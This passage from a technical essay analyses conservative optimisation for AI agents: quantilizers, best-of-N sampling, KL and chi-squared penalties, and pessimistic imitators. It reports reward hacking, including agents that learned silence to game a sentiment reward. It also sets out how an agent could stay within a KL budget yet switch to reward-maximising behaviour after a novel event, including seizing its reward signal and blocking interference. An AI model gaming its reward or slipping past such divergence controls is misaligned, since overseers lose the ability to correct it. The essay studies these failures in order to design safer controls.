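The results against imitation were much weaker. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat imitation at hopping, but those with larger q did not. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. Pinball was the only task in which the hidden part was never positive, and so the only one where the theory implied an advantage. Lack of data may be part of the reason, since the top hundredth of 380 games is only about four games. Carey also notes that the trained network only approximates the quantilizer to which the theorems apply. The paper's description of its methods gives q as between 0.125 and 0.5,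 although its best result came at 0.01. The experiments show that imitating good demonstrations is safer than optimising a bad proxy, but they give little reason to prefer quantilizing to plain imitation.

### Choosing the fraction

A quantilizer can fail even when it makes only one choice. If only harmful plans score highly, any small q selects them, and the designer needs a better score. If there are good plans near the top of the ranking, q may still be so large that the quantilizer mostly picks mediocre plans, or so small that only the misjudged plans at the very top remain. The designer cannot see the hidden cost, so they cannot easily tell whether q is too large or too small.

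One alternative is to sample from all plans that score within, say, 10% of the best one. This excludes mediocre plans, but if a few plans are mistakenly scored far above the rest, only those remain. Another is to discard the plans with the very highest scores as well as those with low scores. This makes sense if the designer has reason to think the score is least reliable at the top. Taylor's bound does not depend on this assumption, and without it, discarding the top plans only lowers the expected score.

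The designer can also set up the task so that an ordinary plan scores nearly as well as any other. Suppose an agent must make one paper clip, gets no credit for a second, and has wire and pliers in front of it. The obvious plan and many small variations on it get nearly the maximum score, so high-scoring plans probably make up a fair share of the base distribution. The designer has to judge correctly that such a plan exists, which people can usually do for tasks they could complete themselves.

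### Is a quantilizer only a weakened optimiser?

Critics object that a quantilizer is equivalent to a perfect optimiser with a short output. Of 100 plans drawn at random, about one will be in the top hundredth, and it takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, to specify which. An optimiser limited to slightly more output than that could therefore match a quantilizer with q = 0.01. The reverse also holds if short computer programs are common in the base distribution, because the optimiser's best short plan then has a substantial base probability. They conclude that if limiting an AI's output isn't enough to control it, quantilizing isn't either.

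The reverse part of the argument does not carry over to a human-like distribution, because even if a short program might produce a catastrophe, people may be extremely unlikely to write it. With q = 0.01, the agent also has little power to choose among human plans. The objection is much stronger when q is tiny. With q = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the cap lets a plan become about 10³⁰ times as likely, so it rules out almost nothing.

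Another worry is that an agent that wants only a fairly good result might build a maximiser to get it. MIRI replies that building a maximiser may be a good way to reach a target score, but not necessarily to quantilize. If people would almost never hand over control like this, a quantilizer will rarely do so either. MIRI makes the same argument about seizing resources. The protection comes from the base distribution, not from the random choice. If that distribution gave equal probability to every possible sequence of actions, the top hundredth might consist largely of plans that seize resources, because resources help with almost any goal. People now routinely delegate work to AI agents, so a model of their current behaviour may not treat delegation as unusual.

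### Versions for language models

*Quantilization*, a reference page on an AI safety forum, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. But a developer can approximate one fairly easily with a language model by sampling many answers, scoring them, and choosing at random among the best. Best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers and returns the one with the highest score, is more common.

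Best-of-N has the same kind of cap. It can return an answer only if that answer is among the N samples, which happens with probability at most N times the answer's base probability. Best-of-100 therefore has the same bound on hidden harm as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. Its expected score is slightly lower, with answers at the 99th percentile on average, compared with the 99.5th for the quantilizer. As with a quantilizer, the bound applies to each answer separately, so risks build up over a long conversation or task.

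Within that bound, a higher N can still make answers worse. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. As N grows, true quality often rises and then falls, while the proxy reward keeps rising. They prove that for best-of-N and some related methods, average true quality can change direction at most once, so there is a single best setting.

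One remedy they study is soft best-of-N, which randomly picks one of the N answers, choosing answer i with probability proportional to exp(λrᵢ). Here rᵢ is the answer's proxy reward, and λ controls how strongly the choice favours higher scores. In one test, they took 60,000 answers to a single prompt from a small language model and made the proxy wrong only for the top-scoring ones. Even when it was wrong for just the top 5%, a well-chosen λ gave about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-N once N reached about 50. But finding the best λ required a sample of true scores. Such a sample can be used to correct for the errors it reveals, whereas Taylor's bound also covers unmeasured harms.

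The same approach has had some success with robots. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft selection among 75 candidate actions in models that control a robot from images and instructions. Without selection, the robot completed 43.8% of tasks safely. Some settings of the soft rule raised this by 8 to 9 percentage points, but a very soft rule lost most of the gain. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead subtracts a penalty from the score of answers that look unlike the model's typical output, because the scoring model may be accurate only on typical answers.

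If developers have several models and believe that some of them are safe, they can use the models to check one another. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) draws an answer from one of the models at random and compares the probabilities that all of them assign to it. Suppose the developers believe that two of three models are safe, and the answer's probabilities under the three models are 0.1, 0.001 and 0.001. The method accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the two lowest numbers divided by the average of all three, which is about 3%. If it rejects the answer, it draws again, and if it has accepted nothing after a set number of draws, it gives no answer.

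*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest recent relative of the quantilizer. The method starts with a safe policy and an optimised one, and limits how many times more likely the optimised policy can make any action than it is under the safe policy. The user chooses an acceptable rate of violations instead of a fraction q. The method then uses records of what happened under the safe policy to look for the loosest cap that keeps the estimated rate below that level. If the capped policy would take a recorded action ten times as often as the safe one did, that record counts ten times as much in the estimate.

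In one experiment, a small language model designed sequences for an artificial problem meant to resemble one in molecular biology. Without the cap, more than 80% of its samples soon broke the rules for a valid sequence. With the acceptable violation rate set above 60%, the capped model found slightly better sequences than the uncapped one, probably because it wasted fewer attempts. The guarantee holds only on average over situations, so it doesn't show that any particular action is safe. It also requires someone to recognise violations in the records. Because the method allows for the worst outcome on the next case, certifying a violation rate of one in a million would take at least about a million recorded cases.

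## Penalising divergence from a trusted policy

A quantilizer limits how much more likely each plan can become, but within its top fraction it ignores how much better one plan scores than another. With a divergence penalty, the agent pursues the proxy reward but loses some reward for every nat by which its behaviour departs from the base policy, so it weighs a plan's score against its familiarity. We assume for now that people fully trust the base policy, since further problems arise if it is only a learned copy of trusted behaviour.

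This form of conservatism is common in practice. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers start with a model that predicts text and train a separate reward model on people's judgments of its answers. They then use RL to train the text model to score well on the reward model, with a penalty for KL divergence from the original text model. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) say the penalty is mainly meant to limit the damage from errors in the reward model, by keeping the text close to the kind that model was trained on. Some developers leave the penalty out when they train models to reason.

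### The objective and its solution

Let r(x) be the proxy reward of plan x, and let P and Q be the agent's and the base policy's distributions over plans, as before. The agent maximises

E[ r(x) ] − β · D(P ‖ Q)

The expectation is over the plans that the agent picks. β is the price of divergence, in units of reward per nat. The best distribution is

P*(x) = Q(x) · exp( r(x)/β ) / Z, where Z = Σₓ Q(x) · exp( r(x)/β )

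The agent gets its best distribution, P*, by multiplying each plan's base probability by exp(r(x)/β) and dividing by Z so that the probabilities sum to 1. Writing out the KL divergence and collecting terms shows that, for any P, the objective equals β ln Z − β · D(P ‖ P*). The first term doesn't depend on P, and the second is zero when P = P* and negative otherwise, so P* maximises the objective.

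Suppose a plan has a base probability of 0.01 and scores 1 point more than every other plan. Its odds relative to the other plans rise by a factor of exp(1/β). With β = 0.5, the factor is about 7.4 and the plan's probability rises to 7%. With β = 0.2, the factor is about 148 and the probability rises to 60%. With β = 0.1, the agent follows the plan more than 99% of the time.

If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the penalty limits how much more likely any plan can become than it was under the trusted policy, much as a quantilizer does. With β = 0.2, the limit is a factor of about 148. But many reward models have no upper limit. If the reward model overrates a one-in-a-million plan by 5 points and β is still 0.2, the error outweighs the penalty, and the agent follows that plan more than 99.99% of the time.

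### What a KL budget allows

Instead of fixing the penalty weight β, developers can fix a KL budget b, which limits the total divergence over an episode. The solution has the same form, with β set so that the total divergence equals b. In practice, developers often adjust β during training to keep the divergence near a target.

A budget limits how likely any event can become, however large the errors in the reward. Suppose an event, such as a particular kind of disaster, has probability p under the base policy and p′ under the agent. Sort all plans into those that lead to the event and those that don't. Merging plans into groups never increases KL divergence, so

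b ≥ p′ · ln( p′/p ) + (1 − p′) · ln( (1 − p′)/(1 − p) )

The right-hand side is the sum of p′ · ln(1/p) and (1 − p′) · ln(1/(1 − p)), minus the entropy of a choice between two outcomes with probabilities p′ and 1 − p′. That entropy is at most ln 2, and (1 − p′) · ln(1/(1 − p)) is never negative, so

p′ ≤ ( b + ln 2 ) / ln(1/p)

For a one-in-a-million event, ln(1/p) is about 13.8, so a budget of 1 nat allows a probability of at most 12%, and a budget of 10 nats at most 77%. Solving the first inequality exactly gives about 9.5% and 76%, so the simplified bound is close here. For very small budgets it is too loose, and the designer should use the first inequality.

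Excluding a rare disaster therefore requires a tiny budget. To keep the probability of a one-in-a-million event below one in 1,000, the designer can allow only about 0.006 nats of divergence. With that budget, the agent could raise the probability of a useful plan from a base of 1% to only about 2.3%.

At the same KL divergence, quantilizing limits rare plans far more strictly than a KL budget does. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, from its base distribution, and it chooses a one-in-a-million plan at most once in 10,000 attempts. An agent with a KL budget of 4.6 nats could choose that plan 38% of the time. The budget limits only the average log-ratio between the agent's distribution and the base distribution, so the agent can have a very high log-ratio on one rare plan if it keeps the log-ratios on ordinary plans low.

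The KL budget has an advantage in long tasks because it covers the whole episode. A quantilizer that chose each step separately could complete the earlier ten-step fraud every time, but that requires a KL divergence of 10 × ln 10, or about 23 nats. An agent limited to 10 nats could complete it at most about 46% of the time, and one limited to 1 nat at most about 7%.

This protection depends on the total divergence over an episode, which is the expected sum of the divergences at each step. A divergence of 0.01 nats per token (a word or part of a word) comes to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to consider the total rather than the average per token, which can look small in a long episode even when the total is large enough to let the agent cause a disaster.

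### True reward rises, then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, reports the best-known measurements of what happens as divergence grows. They chose one reward function to represent what people really want and a simpler one as the proxy. The two were very similar on the base policy's behaviour. They then optimised the proxy, sometimes with a KL penalty, and used the KL divergence from the base policy to measure how far the optimisation had gone. As the divergence grew, true reward first rose and then fell, a pattern called over-optimisation. Cohen and colleagues describe the curve as roughly quadratic.

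*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) used a similar set-up, with a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The base policy had a true reward of 16.4. Training on the proxy without a penalty reduced it to 9.2, while training with the best KL penalty raised it only slightly, to 16.8.

Developers cannot find the peak from the penalty alone. They would need some measure of true reward, which the researchers had in the experiments only because they had defined it.

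### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa and colleagues treat the proxy reward as the true utility plus an error, and show that whether a KL penalty can work depends on how often the error is extreme. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. Stock-market returns are an example.

If the base policy's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at an arbitrarily small divergence from it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the proxy's error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the base policy. An agent could raise the chance of an error above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in 100, which adds at least 10 to its average reward and about 0.15 nats of divergence. Or it could raise the chance of an error above a million to one in 100,000, which also adds at least 10 but only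 0.0003 nats. The larger the errors the agent seeks, the less it has to diverge for the same gain. It behaves like the base policy nearly all the time, so its true utility hardly changes, and its high average comes from a few extremely overrated answers. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

When the error is light-tailed, raising the threshold doesn't reduce the divergence needed. If the error exceeds t with probability e⁻ᵗ, adding 10 to the average in this way takes about 10 nats at either threshold. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true utility, and true utility has a light tail but no upper limit, then weakening the penalty enough can raise the agent's true utility as high as one likes.

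The independence condition matters a great deal. Suppose true utility follows a standard normal distribution. Suppose also that answers within one standard deviation of the average have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2, while all other answers are scored perfectly. The error averages zero at every level of quality, but an agent that demands ever higher scores ends up with middling answers, because only those can be overrated.

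A similar result applies to quantilizers. Kwa and colleagues consider an agent that picks at random among outputs scoring above a threshold. If the scoring error is independent of true utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings average true utility back to the base level. A smaller q could then undo the improvement from a moderate q.

They also tested whether two open reward models produce heavy-tailed rewards. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and used the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. The rewards looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed, except that the larger model's scores on random sequences were ambiguous. They then searched for sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average reward, while diverging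 from the trusted policy by more than 13 nats.

So heavy tails probably don't explain the over-optimisation that Gao, Schulman and Hilton found. Kwa and colleagues think the more likely cause is that errors depend on true utility, as when the features that fool a reward model also make an answer worse. They admit that a better search might still find heavy tails. Their theorem shows that bad policies with high scores and low divergence exist, but not that training would find them.

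Capping the reward would rule out catastrophic Goodhart, but it can create a new error. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

### Other measures of divergence

The weak protection against rare disasters comes partly from the logarithm in KL divergence, so a different measure might do better. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to the same event. With a limit of 0.05, no event can become more than 5 percentage points more likely than under the trusted policy. But the agent can put those 5 points on a plan that people would never follow, which any finite limit on KL divergence would rule out.

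Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on total variation from the base policy, an action can become more likely than it was under that policy only if it maximises expected proxy reward. If any other action had gained probability, the agent could shift a little of that gain to a maximising action and raise its expected proxy reward without moving further from the base policy. The result holds even if the base policy is perfectly trusted. This is a serious defect, because designers impose the limit out of fear of the actions that maximise the proxy, and those are the only actions that can become more likely.

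The chi-squared divergence goes the other way and penalises rare behaviour much more heavily than KL divergence does:

χ²(P ‖ Q) = Σₓ P(x) · ( P(x)/Q(x) − 1 )

The chi-squared penalty grows with the ratio of the new policy's probability to the trusted policy's, while the KL penalty grows with the logarithm of that ratio. Making Move 37 certain gives a chi-squared divergence of 9,999, compared with a KL divergence of 9.2 nats.

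The table compares these limits with the cap that a quantilizer imposes on the ratio itself. It assumes a base probability of 1% for a useful plan and one in a million for a disaster. For each limit, the middle column gives the highest probability of disaster if the limit is just loose enough for the useful plan to reach 50%. The last column gives the highest probability of the useful plan if the limit is just tight enough to keep the disaster at or below 0.1%.

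| What the designer limits | Disaster, if the useful plan can reach 50% | Useful plan, if the disaster can reach only 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 49% | 1.1% |
| KL divergence | 15% | 2.3% |
| Chi-squared divergence | 0.5% | 11% |
| Ratio of probabilities | 0.005% | 100% |

Cohen and colleagues defend KL divergence by arguing that other measures behave much worse. That is true of total variation, but chi-squared divergence and a cap on the ratio are both better than KL divergence at preventing rare disasters. KL divergence has the practical advantage of being easy to calculate, one token at a time, while training a language model.

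### Actions or visited states

The usual penalty compares the actions the two policies would take in each situation. Laidlaw and colleagues propose instead comparing how often the policies visit each state, or how often each combination of state and action occurs. Kosoy's quantilal policies are also based on how often each state is visited.

In long tasks, an agent can stay close to the base policy in its actions but still reach very different states. In a simulation of a person with type 1 diabetes, an agent controls the insulin dose, and the proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. An agent that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the base policy in its actions, but the small differences add up. The patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range, where the base policy rarely lets it go. A divergence budget for the whole episode would count these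 differences in full, but the action penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues tested averages them over time.

They also give a guarantee for chi-squared divergence between visits. Let ρ be the correlation between proxy and true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Measure the agent's gains over the base policy in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. Then

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · ( proxy gain − √( (1 − ρ²) · χ² ) )

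If ρ is 0.8, the proxy gain is 1 and χ² is 1.5, the true gain is at least 0.33. If the same proxy gain requires a χ² of 4, the bound is −0.25, so the agent may be worse than the base policy. The idea behind the bound is that designers choose a proxy because it works for ordinary behaviour, and it is likely to fail in situations that ordinary behaviour rarely reaches.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties on simulated tasks in which optimising the proxy alone does badly. In the traffic task, the agent controls a few cars among human drivers, and the proxy is average speed. Without a penalty, its cars block the on-ramps so that traffic on the highway moves freely, and drivers on the ramps wait indefinitely. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs (higher is better). "Visits" means visits to combinations of state and action.

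| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on visits | Chi-squared on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

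Every penalty prevented most of the damage. Comparing visits instead of actions made the largest difference in the glucose task, where the action penalty didn't improve on the base policy. Switching from KL to chi-squared divergence helped a lot in the tomato task, which is a small grid puzzle, but only a little elsewhere. In the chatbot test, each answer counts as a single action, so comparing actions is the same as comparing visits. Chi-squared divergence gave 16.9 in that test and KL gave 16.8, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs with KL.

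These results make all the penalties look better than they would in practice, because the table shows each one at the strength that gave the highest true reward. A designer who can't observe the true reward can't choose the strength that way. Comparing visits is also harder to do. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to tell the agent's visits from the base policy's, and use its output to estimate the divergence.

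Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider that guarantee weak. They train the agent against the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. If g is the proxy gain, this leads to the bound

true gain ≥ ρ · g − √(1 − ρ²) · √( χ² − g² )

The penalty now applies only to the part of the change in visits that the proxy doesn't account for. In the example above, with ρ = 0.8, g = 1 and χ² = 1.5, the guaranteed gain rises from 0.33 to 0.38. Both bounds are positive exactly when g² is greater than (1 − ρ²) · χ², so the new one doesn't prove that any additional policy beats the base policy, but it does change which policies training favours. Liu and colleagues report better worst-case rewards than the earlier method in five environments, and higher average rewards with less variation across a wide range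 of correlations. The averages are more informative, because the method optimises the worst case directly.

### Does distance track danger?

Farquhar and colleagues object that a policy's distance from the base policy is not directly connected to how dangerous, hard to supervise, or surprising its actions are. They add that designers can't easily judge how strong the penalty should be, especially if the overseer can't detect reward hacking.

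The best argument for linking distance from the base policy to danger relies on trust in that policy. If careful people almost never cause a certain disaster, a policy that often causes it must be far from theirs. Limiting the distance therefore limits how often the AI causes the disaster, and nobody has to know in advance which plans are dangerous. The penalty also discourages many harmless plans that are far from human ones, which reduces performance but not safety. The argument fails for harmful things that people often do, such as glancing at a phone while driving.

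A designer can derive a KL budget from the base policy's rate of disasters and the highest rate they would accept. Laidlaw and colleagues' bound gives a penalty strength that depends on the correlation ρ. Both the budget and the penalty strength can be set without catching the agent in a hack, which partly answers the question of how strong the penalty should be.

But the designer must estimate these quantities from the base policy's behaviour, which rarely includes rare disasters. Suppose the proxy matches the true reward perfectly except in a one-in-a-million state, where the true reward is a million standard deviations lower. The correlation is then only about 0.001. A designer who checked 10,000 samples would have a 99% chance of never seeing that state, and so concluding that the correlation was 1 and no penalty was necessary.

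Distance from the trusted policy measures surprise in a statistical sense, because it penalises behaviour that is rare under that policy. It is a much weaker measure of how hard a plan is to supervise. An accounting agent that wrote all its letters in rhyming verse would use up a large KL budget, though anyone could see what it was doing. An agent that approved one false invoice among thousands of real ones would use almost none, because accountants usually approve invoices.

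## When the trusted baseline is a learned copy or keeps moving

To calculate a divergence penalty, a developer needs to know how likely the trusted policy is to take each action in each situation. People can't supply these probabilities. A lawyer drafting a contract, for example, doesn't know how likely she was to choose each word. Developers therefore train a model to predict what people do and use its probabilities instead. According to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), the trusted policy for a language model is usually a frozen copy of the model itself, saved after supervised fine-tuning on example answers and before any RL.

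A divergence penalty keeps the agent close to a learned copy of human behaviour. The copy may give small probabilities to things people would never do. It may also change, because developers update it or machines write more of the text it learns from.

### Close to the copy but far from people

KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, as Cohen and colleagues show with an example with only two outcomes. The inequality holds for ordinary distances, so if a house is within a mile of the church, and the church is within a mile of the station, then the house is within two miles of the station.

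Suppose that careful accountants never delete a company's ledger, and that a model of them gives deletion a probability of 1 in 1,000. The accountants' divergence from the model is ln(1/0.999), or about 0.001 nats, so the model seems to be an excellent copy. An agent that deletes the ledger 1% of the time diverges from the model by only 0.014 nats. But the agent's divergence from the accountants is infinite, because their probability of deleting the ledger is zero.

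This happens because training and the safety penalty measure divergence in opposite directions. Training a predictor reduces the divergence of people from the model, D(people ‖ model). That loss rises sharply when the model gives a low probability to something people do, but very little when it gives a small probability to something they never do. The safety penalty uses D(agent ‖ model), so those small probabilities determine how much the agent is penalized for doing things people never do.

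More data helps in familiar situations. After a million recorded cases in which no accountant deleted the ledger, a sensible model would put the chance of deletion at around one in a million. In a new kind of situation there are no records, so the model has to treat more actions as possible.

### How an agent can exploit a careful imitator

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem is about an ideal imitator in such new situations. The imitator starts with every computer program that could describe how the demonstrators behave. It gives a program of n bits an initial weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler descriptions start out more credible. As it observes people's actions, it shifts weight toward the programs that predicted them well. Its prediction is the weighted average of the programs' predictions. This method is called Solomonoff induction. No computer can carry it out exactly, but theorists use it as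 a model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning.

Suppose E is an event that has never happened before and that a short program can recognise, such as the company's bank balance passing a billion dollars. Every program in the imitator's collection has a twin that behaves identically until E happens, then follows a plan that earns nearly the highest possible reward. The twin needs extra code to recognise E, calculate the reward and search for such a plan. If this code is at most Δ bits long, the twin's initial weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original program's.

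Until E happens, a program and its twin make the same predictions, so data from before E cannot favour one over the other. When E happens, the twins together still hold at least a 2^(−Δ) share of the total weight. In effect, the imitator assigns at least that much probability to these people maximising reward from then on.

The agent can exploit this credence. If it switches to the reward-maximising plan when E happens, the imitator's probability for any sequence of its actions is at least 2^(−Δ) times the agent's own. The log-ratio between them therefore never exceeds Δ · ln 2, and so

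D(agent ‖ imitator) ≤ Δ · ln 2 ≈ 0.69 Δ nats

If Δ were 20 bits, the switch would add at most about 14 nats of divergence, and it would add them only once. After the agent's first few unusual actions, the imitator predicts that the new behaviour will continue, so later actions add almost nothing. The limit is the same whether the plan lasts an hour or ten years. The agent can also copy the imitator perfectly until E happens, which adds no divergence and leaves the full allowance for the switch.

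The bound is the same however the demonstrators behave, even if they would never do anything like the reward-maximising plan. More data helps only by using up simple events, so that the agent has to wait for a more complicated one. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as training data is added, the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

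The proof of that last result relies on the passage of time. Reaching step 10¹⁰⁰ is an event with a very short description, and it is certain to be new when it happens. But that step is so far away that the result doesn't show that a simple new event will come soon. Cohen and colleagues' comparison with self-driving cars is more persuasive. Developers have enormous datasets, but their cars still encounter road conditions that have never occurred before.

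### What the theorem assumes

The theorem proves only that some policy has both nearly maximal reward and low divergence from the imitator. To conclude that the agent is dangerous, one must also assume that getting nearly maximal reward is harmful and that the agent is capable enough to find a plan that does so. Cohen and colleagues have in mind an agent that takes control of its own reward signal and stops people from interfering. If both assumptions hold, an agent that gets the most reward its budget allows will be dangerous whenever the budget is large enough for the switch, because any safe policy would get less reward.

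The size of Δ is much less clear. It includes a constant that Cohen and colleagues call small, for the code that carries out a search, applies Bayes' rule and checks a few conditions. Even a compact program could easily take several hundred bits. With Δ = 500, the bound is about 350 nats, so the theorem doesn't prove that a budget of 10 or 20 nats is unsafe. The switch may take far fewer nats than the bound, but the theorem doesn't show how many fewer.

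A quantilizer that chose once among whole policies would limit the switch far more strictly than a KL budget does at the same divergence, as it would for other rare plans.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues also tested part of the argument on a real language model, the original version of Mixtral-8x7B, which was trained only to predict text. In a written conversation, an RL agent wrote a teacher's lines and Mixtral wrote a student's. After each student reply, a separate model rated how positive the reply sounded from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. Each episode ended after 256 tokens. The base policy was Mixtral's predictions of what a teacher would write.

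They first tried the usual method, a fixed penalty for each token. The agent ignored the penalty when it found a rewarding enough strategy, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this also kept the agent from learning. They then designed the agent's network to have a KL budget for the whole episode and to choose how much of the remaining budget to use on each token. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, and discarded one of the four because it had learned too little.

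The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and empty lines fit many replies into 256 tokens. The 20-nat agents used much of their divergence budget early on to establish this pattern. Mixtral then predicted more silence, so staying silent added little further divergence. These agents also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for even more replies. The 10-nat agents had too small a budget to do all of this, but they used nearly all of it to move toward silence, with moderate success.

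OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. It judged the base policy's teacher better than the 10-nat agents' 84.7% of the time, and better than the 20-nat agents' 88.7% of the time. The 10-nat agents beat the 20-nat ones in 82.3% of comparisons. GPT-3.5-turbo also rated the base policy's teacher more complex and unpredictable than the 10-nat agents' 71% of the time, and than the 20-nat agents' 96% of the time.

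Cohen and colleagues then doubled the episode length to 512 tokens without increasing the budget. Even though this halved the average divergence per token, the teacher was silent about as often as before with a budget of 10 nats, and more often with 20, because more of the conversation came after the switch.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't test whether the policies with the highest rewards tend to be simple. Silence is a simple strategy, but not because it is the best one for this reward. The agents also didn't wait for an unprecedented event before changing their behaviour. Mixtral is not an explicitly Bayesian imitator, although it was trained toward the same goal as ideal Bayesian prediction.

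The experiment also lacks a comparison with a perfect baseline. A budget of 10 nats is loose even if the base policy is exactly the trusted one, so some of the silence might have appeared even if the penalty had used real teachers' probabilities. Cohen and colleagues argue that the copy was at fault because e¹⁰ is about 22,000, and they doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student. This is plausible, but it is a guess about Mixtral's training data. For the 20-nat agents, the corresponding figure is about one in 485 million, which is much harder to judge. The experiment is good evidence that an agent can push a language model into a simple pattern and keep it there with only a small divergence penalty, but weaker evidence that this happens because the model is a copy.

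### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with the pessimistic one from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). This imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any credible model of the demonstrator assigns it, rather than averaging over all its models. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator what to do.

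Suppose the imitator has three credible models of an accountant who is looking at an unusual invoice.

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the invoice | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Call the supplier | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Delete the ledger | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Ask the accountant | – | – | – | 0.25 |

An ordinary imitator would give deletion some probability because of the third model, but the pessimistic imitator gives it none, because at least one credible model assigns zero probability to the accountant doing it.

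The designer chooses a number α that determines which models count as credible. The imitator ranks its models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models above it. A smaller α keeps more models, which makes the imitator safer but also makes it ask more often. If the true model of the demonstrator has initial weight w, it stays in the credible set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. With w = 1/1,000 and α = 1/100,000, this bound is 99%.

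As long as the true model is in the set, the lowest probability for an action can't be higher than the demonstrator's. Every action then adds at least as much to the agent's divergence from the pessimistic imitator as to its divergence from the demonstrator. So any policy within b nats of the pessimistic imitator is also within b nats of the demonstrator, even though the divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. The twins from the theorem may still count as credible, but they can't raise the lowest probability. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

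The agent must be able to decline to act. If the credible models disagree completely, every action has a probability of zero, so any choice would have infinite divergence. The agent should then hand the decision to a person.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the imitator asks less and less often over time. If θₜ is the probability that it asks at step t, and there are A possible actions, the expected sum of θₜ³ over all time is at most

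A · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

The sum is finite, so the probability of asking must approach zero. The bound is far too loose to be useful in practice. In a toy example, an imitator learns to choose restaurants for a travel agency's clients, with 17 possible actions, about half a million candidate models and α = 10⁻¹⁴. If all the models start with equal weight, the bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. Over 20 simulated runs, the imitator asked about 487 times in 32,768 steps, or 1.5% of the time, and never lost a client through bad recommendations.

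The method isn't yet practical for systems such as language models. Nobody knows how to find the lowest probability over all credible models of human behaviour, or how to approximate it reliably. Developers could train several models and take the lowest probability any of them gives, but models with similar training may all miss the same possibilities. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover every relevant possibility. The guarantee also requires one of the candidate models to describe the demonstrator exactly, and the designer has to estimate that model's initial weight to choose α. Finally, a person must be available whenever the agent asks.

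### Resetting the reference

The base policy can also move. Some developers periodically replace it with the current version of the agent, then continue training while penalizing divergence from the new one. Each round permits only a small change, but the changes compound. If the agent can make any plan up to 10 times as likely in each round, six rounds can make a plan a million times as likely. A disastrous plan that started with a one-in-a-million probability could become nearly certain, even though the agent stayed within its limit in every round.

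A KL penalty has the same problem. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, derive what happens if training finds the best policy in every round. In terms of the penalty weight β, the original base policy Q and the reward r, the policy after t rounds is

Pₜ(x) ∝ Q(x) · exp( t · r(x)/β )

So t rounds with a penalty weight of β give the same result as one round with a weight of β/t. As the number of rounds grows, the penalty effectively disappears.

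The table below uses the earlier example of a plan that has an original probability of 1% and scores 1 point more than every other plan, with β = 0.5. It shows the plan's probability after each round and the agent's KL divergence, in nats, from the latest reference and from the original base policy.

| Round | Probability of the plan | Divergence from latest reference | Divergence from original |
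|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 36% | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 80% | 0.42 | 3.20 |
| 4 | 97% | 0.12 | 4.32 |

The divergences in the four rounds add up to less than 1 nat, but the final policy is more than 4 nats from the starting policy. A developer who compared each new policy only with the latest reference would see small changes that eventually shrink.

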